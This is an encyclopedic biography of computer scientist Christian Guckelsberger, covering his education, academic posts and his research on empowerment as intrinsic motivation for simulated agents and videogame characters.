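# Christian Guckelsberger: education, research and academic career

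## Education and posts, from Mainz to Aalto University

Christian Guckelsberger is a computer scientist and art historian who works on creativity in artificial intelligence. He is Assistant Professor in Creative Technologies at Aalto University in Espoo, outside Helsinki, where he leads a research group in the Department of Computer Science. He studies how software could be creative, alone or with people, and how people judge and use software that already produces images, text and games. Much of this research uses videogames.

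*Christian Guckelsberger*, his page on the university's website, listed three further roles in late 2026. He is an Academy Research Fellow, on a four-year fellowship from Finland's main public research funder, and a principal investigator in the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI). He also belongs to the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a network of machine-learning researchers. The page no longer lists him as a Visiting Research Fellow at Queen Mary University of London, a title he still used in a February job advertisement, *PhD (4y) & Postdoc (2y) positions to work on Autotelic Creative AI* (Guckelsberger, 2026). That post may have ended during the year, or the page may just leave it out.

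### Computational creativity and motivation

Computational creativity is a research field that tries to build software that is creative, either by itself or together with people. Simon Colton, one of the field's founders and one of Guckelsberger's doctoral supervisors, described the aim in a talk abstract (Queen Mary University of London, *Seminar*, 2018) as handing creative responsibilities over to software. A drawing program has a good deal of this responsibility if it picks its own subject and decides when the picture is finished, but none if it only draws lines where the user drags the mouse.

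Other researchers define the field by how people would judge the result. In *Open-Ended Evolution for Minecraft Building Generation* (2022), the test is whether an unbiased observer would consider what the system makes or does creative. In a biography for Queen Mary, Guckelsberger likewise wrote of systems that unbiased observers would deem creative in their own right. "Unbiased" matters because a viewer might think less of a picture just because a machine painted it. "Creative" is harder to define. In Aalto University's *Ask a scientist* interview, Guckelsberger gave the usual definition, the production of things that are both new and valuable, but called it only one view because society keeps renegotiating what the word means.

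His own approach starts from motivation. People are intrinsically motivated when they do something for its own sake, for example out of curiosity, and extrinsically motivated when they do it for a separate outcome, such as money or a grade. Someone who sketches the neighbour's cat because she likes to draw is intrinsically motivated. If she sketches it for the neighbour's money, her motivation is extrinsic, and she loses that reason to draw when the neighbour stops paying, though the two drawings may look the same.

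Programs have a rough equivalent. A game-playing program that learns by maximising its score works towards a goal that a designer set from outside. Researchers can instead give it a reward signal computed from its own experience, such as one that rises when it meets something it failed to predict. A person still writes the formula for that signal, but the formula doesn't refer to a particular task. The method doesn't depend on the program enjoying anything.

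In his doctoral thesis, *Intrinsic Motivation in Computational Creativity Applied to Videogames*, Guckelsberger (2020) argued that most creative software is extrinsically motivated and that this limits both how creative it is and how creative it seems. He took it as known that intrinsic motivation drives much of human creativity. *Informing Artificial Intelligence Generative Techniques using Cognitive Theories of Human Creativity* (2018), however, says that people usually think of human creativity as extrinsically motivated and only sometimes as its own reward. It also lists intrinsic motivation among the ideas from psychology that computational models of creativity did not yet include, and leaves open whether they could handle it. The first point does little to weaken Guckelsberger's argument, which needs curiosity to drive only some human creativity, and curiosity can also motivate people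 who are paid. The second point describes roughly the gap he set out to fill with his doctorate.

### Mainz, Glasgow and Darmstadt, 2007–2014

According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Guckelsberger, 2025), Guckelsberger studied at the Johannes Gutenberg University in Mainz, Germany, from 2007 to 2014 and earned two first-class degrees. These were a Bachelor of Science in computer science and a Magister Artium, the older German arts degree at master's level, in art history, computer science and business.

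The university gave prizes to both degree theses, in 2013 and 2014. Guckelsberger wrote the bachelor's thesis with the Adaptive Systems Research Group at the University of Hertfordshire in England, on how looking ahead affects the survival of simulated agents when resources are short. For the Magister thesis, Guckelsberger designed and tested algorithms that recommend works in art collections that a visitor would find new and unexpected, instead of the usual recommendations of more of what somebody already likes.

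Midway through these studies, Guckelsberger spent an exchange year at the University of Glasgow, from 2010 to 2011, on a stipend from the German Academic Exchange Service, and took courses in computer science, arts and media informatics, and art history. In the FCAI interview *Teaching creativity to computers*, Guckelsberger traced both an interest in AI and the question of whether computers could be creative by themselves to Glasgow, and said of the year, "This shaped my future career."

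Guckelsberger also held two student jobs in Darmstadt that had less to do with creativity. From June 2011 to December 2013 he worked in the research department of the software company SAP, designing and building user interfaces for Infostrom, a ten-site project funded by the German research ministry. From May to September 2014 he was a student research assistant at the Technical University of Darmstadt, where he helped to build a tool that evaluates machine-learning experiments automatically and advised on which statistical tests it should use.

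Aalto University's research portal lists 1 March 2013 for the bachelor's degree and 1 March 2014 for the master's. The years agree with the two thesis prizes, but 1 March is doubtful because the portal also gives it for the doctorate, where it is almost certainly wrong.

### The doctorate in London, 2014–2020

Guckelsberger began a doctorate in September 2014 in the Computational Creativity Group at Goldsmiths, University of London, and spent the first two years as a PhD researcher on the What-If Machine, a five-site European Union project on how software might imagine things. The machine generates ideas for fiction.

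The doctoral grant ran from 2014 to 2018 and came from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, through the centre for doctoral training in Intelligent Games and Game Intelligence (IGGI). IGGI trains doctoral researchers in subjects from game design to the automatic testing of games. Queen Mary University of London's *12 fully-funded PhD studentships to start September 2018* (2017) shows that Goldsmiths, Queen Mary and the universities of York and Essex were partners in the centre by 2017.

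In 2018 Guckelsberger moved from Goldsmiths to the Game AI Research Group led by Simon Lucas at Queen Mary. He mentions the move in his Queen Mary biography but gives no reason. He probably moved in the second half of the year, since a paper from June 2018 still gives his address as Goldsmiths.

Aalto's record of the thesis, *Intrinsic Motivation in Computational Creativity Applied to Videogames*, lists Colton and Paul Cairns as supervising professors and Jeremy Gow and Christoph Salge as thesis advisors. Guckelsberger's CV does not distinguish between the two roles.

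Colton's background was in building creative software. *Creative systems for automated code generation*, a page from SensiLab, a research laboratory at Monash University in Melbourne, credits Colton with the What-If Machine and The Painting Fool, a program Colton wants people to take seriously as an artist in its own right. In January 2018 Colton held a chair at Falmouth University and a part-time chair at Goldsmiths, and later held posts at Monash and Queen Mary.

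In *Jeremy Gow*, Gow describes a main interest in computational game design, or how computers can understand play and help people design games. Gow had also been in the Goldsmiths group and joined Queen Mary in August 2018.

Cairns, a computer scientist at York, studies how people experience games. He and Gow co-wrote a 2017 paper with Guckelsberger, Salge and others, which proposed that a game-playing program could replace a human tester and predict what a player would feel. The three British supervisors knew each other's work well by then, as Colton, Gow and Cairns had written a conference paper together in 2010 (Queen Mary University of London, *Dr Jeremy Gow*).

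Salge belonged to the Hertfordshire group that had hosted the bachelor's thesis and to the Game Innovation Lab at New York University. He specialised in intrinsic motivation in artificial agents, especially empowerment, which measures how much an agent's possible actions could change what it later perceives. CORDIS's *Games that auto create content including non player character behaviour* describes a European Marie Skłodowska-Curie project that applied the same idea to game characters. Of the four supervisors, Salge had the expertise closest to the technical core of the thesis.

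During these years, Guckelsberger was also a teaching assistant on a programming course (2016 and 2017) and a guest lecturer on game AI at Goldsmiths.

Guckelsberger made three stays elsewhere during his doctorate. From January to April 2018 he visited Julian Togelius at the Game Innovation Lab in New York. The visit led to *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018), a paper with Salge and Togelius on game characters that act as a player's adversary. It won a best paper award at that year's IEEE Conference on Computational Intelligence and Games.

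Guckelsberger went straight on to an internship at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England, from April to July, under Katja Hofmann. According to CHI PLAY's *Katja Hofmann, Senior Researcher at Microsoft Research Cambridge*, Hofmann leads Project Malmo, which uses the building game Minecraft for AI experiments. Guckelsberger worked on programs that collaborate out of intrinsic motivation.

The third stay was in October 2019 with Hannu Toivonen's Discovery Research Group at the University of Helsinki. It led to a paper on how to fit agency, roughly the capacity to act on one's own account, into a formal framework of creativity. Guckelsberger had been in the city shortly before. HIIT's *Advancing Video Game AI With Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2019) announces his talk on 17 September at the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology and introduces him as just finishing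 a PhD.

Queen Mary awarded the degree on 30 November 2020, according to Aalto's record of the 306-page thesis. Aalto's portal also gives 1 March 2020 for the doctorate, but the November date is better because it comes from the entry for the thesis itself. The March date looks like a placeholder, since the portal gives the same day and month for both Mainz degrees. Queen Mary's game AI group dated its page for the thesis 15 June 2020, so Guckelsberger may well have finished writing months before the formal award.

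### Finland, from 2020

By the time of the award, Guckelsberger had been in Finland for half a year. According to FCAI, two Aalto professors, Perttu Hämäläinen and Antti Oulasvirta, had noticed his demonstrations in videogames and spent about two years persuading him to come. Guckelsberger had already written a paper with Hämäläinen while still at Goldsmiths. *Review of Intrinsic Motivation in Simulation-based Game Testing* (Roohi, Takatalo and colleagues, 2018) surveyed how intrinsic motivation could help software imitate human players.

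He arrived in Helsinki in May 2020 as a postdoctoral researcher at Aalto and FCAI. FCAI is a joint research hub founded by Aalto, the University of Helsinki and the state technical research centre VTT. Its researchers try to develop AI that can work with people in complicated surroundings, and to help Finnish industry modernise. It is a national flagship of the Academy of Finland, now the Research Council of Finland. Guckelsberger joined its work on interactive AI, with Hämäläinen and Oulasvirta as principal investigators.

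Guckelsberger was a visiting researcher at the Institute for Molecular Medicine Finland (FIMM), part of the University of Helsinki, from May 2020 to December 2022, working with Vilja Pietiäinen and Peter Horvath. Covid-19 restrictions had by then closed much of university life, but this project required people on site. Guckelsberger told FCAI that the collaboration had "saved me to a certain extent" in a lonely first year. The group was developing a serology test for the coronavirus, which detects antibodies from an earlier infection in a blood sample. The test used microscope images, and Guckelsberger helped to bring machine learning into the analysis. In March 2022 Pietiäinen, Horvath, Guckelsberger and 29 others published a dataset that appears to come from this project. Guckelsberger's September 2025 CV still listed a patent and a journal article under review.

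Guckelsberger left his three-year postdoctoral contract early. In April 2022 Aalto appointed him Assistant Professor in Creative Technologies, a tenure-track post in computer science with a brief to encourage research across the university's schools. His teaching also spans the schools. He has taught a master's course on games user research since 2021 and has lectured on AI for media, art and design. More recently he developed a doctoral course on research methods.

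Guckelsberger's CV lists a second postdoctoral position from November 2020 to September 2025, co-funded by the Academy of Finland for a project on computational intrinsic motivation. However, Aalto's portal lists the same project from September 2022 to August 2025, and the CV's own list of grants also has it starting in 2022. The later start is more likely. Either way, the project overlapped with the assistant professorship for about three years, so "postdoctoral" here describes the type of grant more than the career stage.

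Guckelsberger made two longer research visits in this period. In November and December 2022, he visited the research company Cross Labs and the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology in Japan to work with researchers on artificial life and cognition, including Olaf Witkowski, Takashi Ikegami and Tom Froese. He also spent a month in Melbourne, from 17 November to 13 December 2024 according to SensiLab's *Investigating the technical foundations and societal impact of creative AI*. Jon McCormack and Alan Dorin hosted him at Monash, and the visit led to a collaboration on the project he now works on in his research fellowship.

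That fellowship runs from September 2025 to 31 August 2029, alongside his assistant professorship. Research Council of Finland's *RCF winter call results* (2025) reports 48 new Academy Research Fellows in the natural sciences and engineering. Aalto had twenty across all fields, and Aalto University's *New Academy Research Fellows and Academy Projects* (2025) names Guckelsberger among them, for a project on autotelic creative AI. An activity is "autotelic" if its purpose is in itself.

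## The 2014 study of empowerment and survival with Daniel Polani

Guckelsberger first encountered empowerment, the idea behind most of his doctoral work, through his bachelor's thesis. He wrote it with the Hertfordshire group of the computer scientist Daniel Polani, who had proposed empowerment with two colleagues in 2005. Guckelsberger and Polani published the results in the journal *Entropy* in June 2014 as *Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Survival and Control*. According to the paper's statement of contributions, they developed the model and the mathematics together, Guckelsberger ran the experiments and wrote the text, and Polani gave feedback on the text.

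### What empowerment measures

Designers often make a program behave sensibly by writing a utility function, which scores situations so that the program can prefer some to others. Each new task needs a new function. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a single function that would suit any animal or robot in any surroundings. They noticed that very different advantages all provide more options. A chimpanzee with high status has more choice of mates, and a person with money can do more things. In the board game Othello, other things being equal, players should prefer positions that leave them more possible moves. They made the same proposal in a second paper that year, *Empowerment*, and their advice to an agent that doesn't know what to do was to keep its options open.

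Klyubin and colleagues quantified this advice using information theory, the mathematics of communication. Noise on a telephone line may change a signal before it reaches the listener. The line's channel capacity is the largest amount of information that the received signal can carry about the sent one. Klyubin and colleagues treated the world as a similar line with the same agent at both ends, sending signals through its actions and receiving them through its later perceptions.

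Call the action A and the later perception S. The world determines how likely each perception is after each action. The mutual information between them, I(S; A), is the uncertainty about S beforehand minus the uncertainty that remains once A is known, and its unit is the bit. It also depends on p(a), the probability with which the agent takes each action, because an agent that always presses the same button sends no information. Empowerment is the value for the best possible choice of these probabilities:

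E = max over p(a) of I(S; A)

A can also stand for a sequence of several actions, with S as the perception at the end. Guckelsberger and Polani call the length of the sequence the agent's mental horizon. The agent doesn't have to carry out any of these sequences. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) point out in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* that empowerment measures how the agent could affect the world, and that the action probabilities that give the maximum differ from the ones it acts on.

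In a deterministic world, where each sequence of actions has exactly one result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. Eight such results give 3 bits, and eleven give 3.46. An agent with a hundred actions that all seem to lead to the same result has no empowerment, since the logarithm of one is zero. Noise also lowers empowerment. If two buttons switch a lamp on and off but the lamp responds correctly only nine times in ten, the agent has about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

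Klyubin and colleagues illustrated empowerment with an agent on an endless square grid that can stay put or move to one of four neighbouring cells. It can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits wherever it stands. An immovable box lowers empowerment nearby to as little as 5.86 bits, because it blocks some routes. A box that the agent can push raises empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the box's final position counts as part of the outcome. This gain disappears if the agent can't perceive the box.

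Empowerment maximisation means choosing actions that lead to states with high empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, suggested that it might guide living things wherever evolution has not yet given them a more specific drive. They studied the measure in settings including a cart with a pole to balance and a Sony AIBO robot dog. There was less evidence from living things. Guckelsberger and Polani cite one experiment, by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith in 2013, in which people doing a control task became frustrated when their empowerment was low and tended to work more efficiently when it was high. This fits the hypothesis, but people may dislike losing control for other reasons.

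In his doctoral thesis, Guckelsberger still described empowerment as little studied. By January 2026, the review *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* included it among the main mathematical accounts of intrinsic motivation.

### Three agents and one food supply

In the 2014 study, Guckelsberger and Polani examined what happens when several agents follow this rule and depend on the same limited resource. They simulated three agents, following the sociologist Georg Simmel, who had argued that a group of three is enough to show many kinds of complex social behaviour. The agents share a stock of 0 to 12 units. Each agent perceives only this stock and its own condition, so it notices the others only through what they take.

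Three agents act in a fixed order for eight rounds. Each agent is dead, in need or satisfied, and on its turn it can eat or idle. Eating uses two units of food. An agent in need becomes satisfied if it eats, and dies if it idles or finds too little food. A satisfied agent stays satisfied if it eats and otherwise returns to being in need. All three start in need, so to stay alive each must eat on its first turn and then at least every second round.

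The agents have a reason to survive even though survival isn't part of the rule. A dead agent can't change anything, so its empowerment is zero. Klyubin and colleagues had already suggested in 2005 that this would let an agent take account of a predator.

An agent chooses between two actions by predicting where each would lead. It first predicts as if it were alone, then adjusts for how much the others will eat and how much the stock will grow. It computes the empowerment of each state it might reach, averages these values for each action, weighted by probability, and takes the action with the higher average. If the two actions tie, the choice is arbitrary.

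Guckelsberger and Polani mainly varied what each agent assumes about the others. In one version, it assumes its peers are greedy and eat at every turn. In the other, it assumes they are parsimonious and eat only as often as they must. The model represents parsimonious peers as tossing a coin between eating and idling. This is a rough approximation, since a peer that really tossed coins could easily skip two meals in a row and die.

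The second variable was scarcity. Three greedy agents would eat 48 units in eight rounds. Scarcity is 0 if the starting stock and its growth add up to 48, and 1 if there is no food. A stock that starts at 12 and grows by one unit per turn supplies 36 units, so scarcity is 0.25. If the stock doesn't grow, scarcity is 0.75.

### The strategies that emerged

With no scarcity, agents that assumed greedy peers and looked more than one step ahead always preferred to eat. The stock grew by exactly one meal per turn, so skipping a meal left it permanently higher and put the lower levels out of reach. Eating kept more levels within reach and so gave more empowerment. Guckelsberger and Polani call this strategy risk-seeking, because a low stock leaves no margin if the others eat more than predicted. The limit of 12 units probably contributed to the result, since near the limit many sequences of actions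 end at the same level.

At a scarcity of 0.25, the preference reversed and the agents preferred a full stock, a strategy that Guckelsberger and Polani call risk-averse. Greedy peers now ate faster than the stock could recover, so it would not return to a high level once it had fallen.

At the same scarcity, agents that assumed their peers were parsimonious developed a mixed strategy. They ate while the stock was high and started saving when it fell below a threshold. Those with longer horizons started saving earlier. At a scarcity of 0.75, agents that looked more than three steps ahead ate sparingly from the start.

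Guckelsberger and Polani argue that these strategies resemble those expected of rational individuals with purpose-designed utility functions, although nobody had programmed an attitude to risk. The University of Hertfordshire later submitted the paper, *Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Control and Survival*, to the Research Excellence Framework 2021, Britain's national assessment of university research. The university described the work as the first demonstration that empowerment needs no explicit model of risk. However, the researchers supplied the agents' assumptions about other agents, and a different assumption produced a different strategy at the same level of scarcity.

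The highest empowerment available in any state, in bits, shows how much these assumptions mattered:

| Scarcity | Peers assumed greedy, 4 steps ahead | Peers assumed greedy, 6 steps ahead | Peers assumed parsimonious, 4 steps ahead | Peers assumed parsimonious, 6 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.46 | 1.95 | 1.73 |
| 0.25 | 3.32 | 3 | 2.14 | 2.1 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1.81 | 0.64 |

The coin toss adds noise, which lowers the figures for parsimonious peers. They are still higher than the figures for greedy peers at a scarcity of 0.75, where an agent that expects greedy peers foresees almost no distinguishable futures.

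### Survival, and agents that gave up

In the second experiment, Guckelsberger and Polani counted how many agents stayed alive. They tested every combination of 27 levels of scarcity, horizons from one to eight steps and both assumptions about peers. They ran each combination 50 times to average out arbitrary choices, for a total of 21,600 runs.

The assumption about peers made little difference by the end of the eight rounds. Survival dropped suddenly at a scarcity the paper gives as 0.47 (its formula gives 0.46). At that level, the stock starts at two units and grows by one per turn. Three hungry agents need six units in the first round, but at most five are available.

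Guckelsberger and Polani then looked at the results after four rounds, because they considered surviving for as long as possible a more realistic goal than surviving the whole experiment. After four rounds, assuming parsimonious peers led to much higher survival when scarcity was above 0.47. At a scarcity of 0.75, all three agents were still alive, even with a horizon of one step. Guckelsberger and Polani concluded that agents behave most efficiently if they assume their peers will do what is best for the whole group.

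The half-time figures exaggerate this advantage. At a scarcity of 0.75, there is food for six meals. Three agents that ate every round would finish it in two rounds and die in the fourth, while three that ate every second round would die in the fifth. Because the half-time count comes after four rounds, a large gap in survival can mean just one more round of life. Six meals could keep one agent alive for the whole run, but not two, and if all three held back equally, they would all starve before the end.

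In the study, agents that looked further ahead saved earlier when food was moderately scarce. When it was very scarce, however, an agent with a long horizon could find that every sequence of actions ended in death. Its empowerment was then zero whether or not it lived through the next round, so it had no reason to prefer eating to idling. Guckelsberger and Polani compare this condition to what the psychologist Martin Seligman called helplessness. They call such agents indecisive and sometimes "suicidal", although the agents score the two options equally and have no wish to die.

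At a scarcity of 0.75, agents that expected greedy peers behaved this way even with a horizon of only one step, once the stock fell below seven units. Expecting greedy peers can therefore be enough to make an agent give up, even without a long horizon. Guckelsberger and Polani suggest matching the horizon to the time an agent could possibly survive, and suspect that a shorter horizon might help by giving the agent a more optimistic view.

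### What the model leaves out

This toy world has two actions, and a single number describes its whole environment. Guckelsberger and Polani kept it small so they could analyse every state, and because the number of futures to compute grows very quickly as states and actions are added. The agents know in advance what eating and idling do, which a real animal or robot would have to learn.

They also don't learn each other's strategies. After each round, an agent compares its prediction with what happened and shifts the relevant probabilities by 0.1. Guckelsberger and Polani kept this correction slow so that it wouldn't obscure the effect of the starting assumptions. The experiments therefore show what follows from a fairly fixed belief about others, but not whether agents would arrive at a useful belief by themselves.

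As a next step, Guckelsberger and Polani proposed letting agents perceive and affect one another directly, so that researchers could study selfishness and altruism. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), Shah, Polani and colleagues extended empowerment to several agents and found that it produced characteristic forms of organisation in a pair of agents joined by a tendon and in a simulated flock.

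### Later work with the Hertfordshire group

Guckelsberger kept up his link with Hertfordshire after he moved to London, mainly through his doctoral supervisor Christoph Salge. He lists talks at the group's seminar in 2016 and 2017. With Salge and others, he also developed coupled empowerment maximisation, in which an agent considers another agent's empowerment as well as its own. They published an early version in *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (2016). In its 2021 entry, Hertfordshire called the *Entropy* paper the basis of a line of game studies and of Salge's European fellowship in New York, worth €251,857. The university was making a case for its own research in that entry, which lists only five citations for the paper.

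In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?* (2016), Guckelsberger and Salge took the idea in a more philosophical direction. Researchers in enactive AI model artificial agents on living things and want the agents' values to come from their own need to keep existing. Guckelsberger and Salge argue that empowerment could provide such values if the agent's existence is precarious, as it was for the three agents in the 2014 simulation.

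Guckelsberger and Polani published together again in 2018, in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, with Martin Biehl as first author and Salge and Simón C. Smith as the other co-authors. Biehl contributed the initial formal analysis, and all five revised it and wrote the article. The paper is about active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston that explains perception and action by a single principle and scores possible actions by a quantity called expected free energy. They separated the theory's method of updating beliefs and choosing actions from this score, and showed mathematically that other intrinsic motivations, including empowerment, could replace it. They left open which motivation would work best in practice.

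## Doctoral research on game characters that help or hinder a player

In his thesis, Guckelsberger set out to show that intrinsic motivation could make creative software more autonomous and more creative, and so more useful to people. A program whose goals all come from a designer has little to guide it when circumstances change in ways the designer did not foresee. He reviewed earlier work in computational creativity and game AI and found that researchers had tried only a few kinds of intrinsic motivation. He chose empowerment and used it to control game characters and to estimate what a game is like to play.

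Videogames suited this work for practical reasons. Designers usually script non-player characters (NPCs) by hand, and the scripts tend to fail when a player does something unexpected or when software generates a level that no designer has seen. A companion that gets stuck in a doorway can spoil a game. Games are also convenient for the mathematics because their rules fix what a character can do and see, which the empowerment formula requires. In a small turn-based game on a grid, a program can work through every possible outcome.

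### Coupled empowerment maximisation

In 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge, Rob Saunders and Colton introduced coupled empowerment maximisation (CEM) for software that creates things with a partner. An agent that maximises only its own empowerment has no particular reason to help or hinder anyone, so CEM also includes another agent's empowerment in the calculation.

Guckelsberger and colleagues open with the example of a painting class. Students who suggest brushes to each other widen each other's options, while a teacher who prescribes a technique temporarily narrows a student's options to help the student master it. They call the teacher's behaviour positive antagonism. If the restriction never ends, it becomes negative antagonism, or sabotage. They examine three existing systems: a group of robots that play tunes to each other, a robot that improvises on the marimba with a pianist, and a program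 that takes turns drawing with a person. None of them challenges its partner on purpose. They suggest that under CEM, the drawing program might display the canvas in greyscale, so that the person has to practise painting in shades of grey.

The calculation for two agents goes as follows. For each of its possible actions, the agent predicts the situations its partner could end up in and computes the partner's empowerment there. It then goes through the partner's possible replies and computes its own empowerment in the situations that follow. It averages both figures, weighted by probability, and combines them:

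score = α × (partner's expected empowerment) + (1 − α) × (own expected empowerment)

The agent takes the action with the highest score. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the partner's term. An adversary uses the same formula with a minus sign in front of that term.

In an invented example, an agent stands in a doorway that its partner wants to use. If it steps aside, the partner has 3 bits of empowerment and the agent has 2. If it stays, the partner has 1 bit and the agent has 4.

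| Agent | Score for stepping aside | Score for staying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive, α = 0.7 | 2.7 | 1.9 | Steps aside |
| Supportive, α = 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.1 | Stays |
| Adversary, α = 0.7 | −1.5 | 0.5 | Stays |

The second agent is nominally supportive but still blocks the door because it gives its own options more weight. The sign alone therefore doesn't determine whether an agent will help.

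The calculation requires a lot of computing, and the amount grows exponentially with the number of agents, since every possible action of one has to be combined with every possible reply of the others. If each character has five actions, one round of turns can go 25 ways with two characters and 625 ways with four. Guckelsberger and colleagues thought this manageable as long as each agent is coupled to only a few others, and pointed to existing approximation methods. In *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018), Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues later tried to speed up the computation with a search method that concentrates on the more promising sequences of actions.

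A more serious problem is that giving a partner more options does not necessarily help them do what they are trying to do. Guckelsberger and colleagues expected the partner's goals to influence the agent's behaviour indirectly, because the agent keeps responding to a partner who is pursuing them. But the formula only counts outcomes that the partner could tell apart, and gives no extra weight to the one the partner wants. For example, a player may want to leave a castle through a narrow tunnel but have more options in the great hall. In many games, players do gain options as they get closer to their goal, since those who are winning usually collect weapons, allies or territory. The 2016 paper had no experiment to test whether this is enough to make the agent helpful.

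### A companion that protects the player

The first test came the same year in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016). The researchers put a companion into a simple dungeon game where the player has to get past enemies and reach a goal. All characters can move, shoot or do nothing. The companion was supposed to keep the player alive, support the player without getting in the way, and look after itself so it could go on helping.

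For this game they added a third term, transfer empowerment, which measures how much the companion's actions could change what the player perceives. It gives the companion a reason to stay where it can be useful. They weighted the player's empowerment at 0.5, transfer empowerment at 0.3 and the companion's own empowerment at 0.2, values they found by trial and error. The companion looked two steps ahead.

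The researchers built four scenes. In the first, an enemy is about to shoot the player, and the companion kills the enemy. Nobody had programmed it to defend the player. It did so because a dead player has no empowerment. At first this worked only if the companion looked far enough ahead to predict the death. In most games a character with one health point left can do everything a healthy one can, so a nonfatal injury leaves empowerment unchanged. The researchers therefore made actions less reliable as health falls. A character with one of four health points left would succeed only a quarter of the time, so preventing injuries now preserved the player's empowerment too.

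The second scene has a corridor between two rooms. If the companion maximised only its own empowerment, it would stay in the middle of its room, because it can move in fewer directions in a corridor. Transfer empowerment outweighed this, and the companion followed the player through.

In the third scene, the companion had to stay close without blocking the player's path, and it tended to settle diagonally next to the player. But it sometimes avoided the player as a threat, because its predictions treated the player as being as likely to shoot it as to do anything else. The researchers corrected this with a rule they call trust, which excludes from the companion's predictions any player action that would probably kill it.

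The researchers ran two versions of the last scene, in which enemies threaten the player and the companion at once. When the player could survive a hit, the companion first saved itself, then killed the player's attacker and finally dealt with its own attacker. When the player had one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself to save the player.

These results describe what one program did in scenes its designers had built for it. No human players took part, so the study did not measure whether anyone would enjoy such a companion, or even notice that it was helping. Neither of the two corrections is specific to one scene, but the researchers added both after watching the companion fail in the scenes they then used as evidence. They regarded the health rule as a shortcut that a longer look-ahead could replace, but considered some form of trust strictly necessary. They also warned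 that their weights might not work in another game.

### An adversary, and a larger test

In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, the prize-winning paper from his visit to New York, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius reversed the sign of the weight on the player's empowerment. The adversary looked three steps ahead, with initial weights of 0.5 on its own empowerment, −0.5 on the player's and 0.1 on transfer empowerment. The game now had lava, tiles that restore health, and turrets that fire when a character steps on a distant trigger. In three experiments, the researchers controlled the player themselves and changed the level, the characters' abilities or the weights to see how the adversary would respond.

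The first experiment took place in an arena divided by a wall. With the starting weights and a ranged weapon, the adversary stayed in its own half and shot the player only if the player entered it. When the researchers gave the player's empowerment much more weight than the adversary's, the adversary chased the player. Once the player could shoot back, the adversary dodged and kept its distance.

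The second experiment used a platform surrounded by lava. An adversary that could push shoved the player into the lava and then blocked every way back. When the researchers also let it heal the player, it still pushed the player into the lava, but once the player was too weak to get back to the platform, it healed the player to keep them alive. A living player who could hardly do anything had very little empowerment but still added to the adversary's own control. When the researchers reduced the weight on the adversary's own empowerment, it let the player die.

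The third experiment separated the two characters and gave the adversary access to the triggers. The adversary fired the turrets the player was walking past, and waited between triggers while the player was out of range. When the player came near, a healthy adversary left the triggers to attack directly, while a weakened one stayed where it was and shot.

One rule with different weights produced quite different opponents, and a designer would be unlikely to script behaviour like the healing trick. The evidence is still qualitative. The researchers chose combinations of abilities and levels that made the largest difference to behaviour, controlled the player, and judged for themselves that the results were surprising. The adversary also had a poor model of the player, which treated the player's moves as random, so walking into lava was as likely as staying on solid ground. The researchers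 proposed a quantitative study with computer-controlled players as the next step.

A later master's thesis at Aalto, which Guckelsberger advised, presented such a study. *A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game playing agents* reports 39,240 runs on 120 maps with varying rules. The player was a program that chose moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations. It scored fewer points with the weights meant to make CEM antagonistic than it did alongside an NPC that acted at random. No supportive behaviour emerged with the weights meant to produce it.

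This is the best evidence so far on whether CEM works as its inventors hoped, and it supports CEM only for hostile characters. A possible explanation is that taking away most of a player's options will usually get in the way of whatever the player wants, while adding options helps only if some of them are useful. The result doesn't prove this, because a search program may have less use for a helper than a person would, and other weights or another game might have given better results. Still, the four scenes from 2016 now look more like a demonstration of what a companion can do under favourable conditions than evidence that it would help in general.

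### Predicting what players feel

Guckelsberger also used empowerment to predict players' experience, rather than to control characters. Software can generate game levels much faster than people can test them, so a developer would like to know in advance how a level will feel. In *Predicting Player Experience without the Player* (2017), Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues proposed having a program play the level, compute an intrinsic motivation measure for the situations it could reach, and use the average as a prediction. This method would not require developers to define what a gap or a monster means.

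Guckelsberger and his colleagues wrote a game called RoboRunner for the study. A robot drives to the right at constant speed, and the player presses one button to make it jump over gaps. The player has two choices while the robot is on the ground, which gives at most 1 bit of empowerment one step ahead, and no choice while it is in the air. The researchers generated levels with an average empowerment of 0.65 bits for the low condition and 0.85 bits for the high one. Below 0.65 the levels were almost unplayable, and above 0.95 they had hardly any gaps.

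Eight people took part, most of them from the university's master's and doctoral programmes in games. Each practised on a level of 0.75 bits, then played one low and one high level, with up to five attempts at each, while saying their thoughts aloud. A short interview followed.

The participants consistently found the low-empowerment levels harder. More than half had to concentrate more on them, and some became tense or angry after failing repeatedly at the same spot. Most still preferred these levels. Almost all felt more passive in the high-empowerment levels, where they often waited for the next gap. One player passed the time by jumping for fun.

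Empowerment therefore distinguished levels that felt different to players. However, low-empowerment levels have shorter platforms and more gaps, and the study did not check whether counting the gaps would have predicted the players' reactions just as well. It also collected no numerical ratings of experience and tested only eight experienced players on one very simple game, so it cannot show how strong the relationship between empowerment and experience is. Guckelsberger and colleagues said they could not tell whether the relationship would hold, or even have the same direction, in other games.

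The preference for low empowerment also suggests that a good companion would sometimes have to hold back. If players enjoy having few options, at least up to a point, an NPC that always tries to give them more could make a game duller. The researchers did not draw this connection, and a one-button game is weak evidence for it.

### Could an artificial agent have values of its own?

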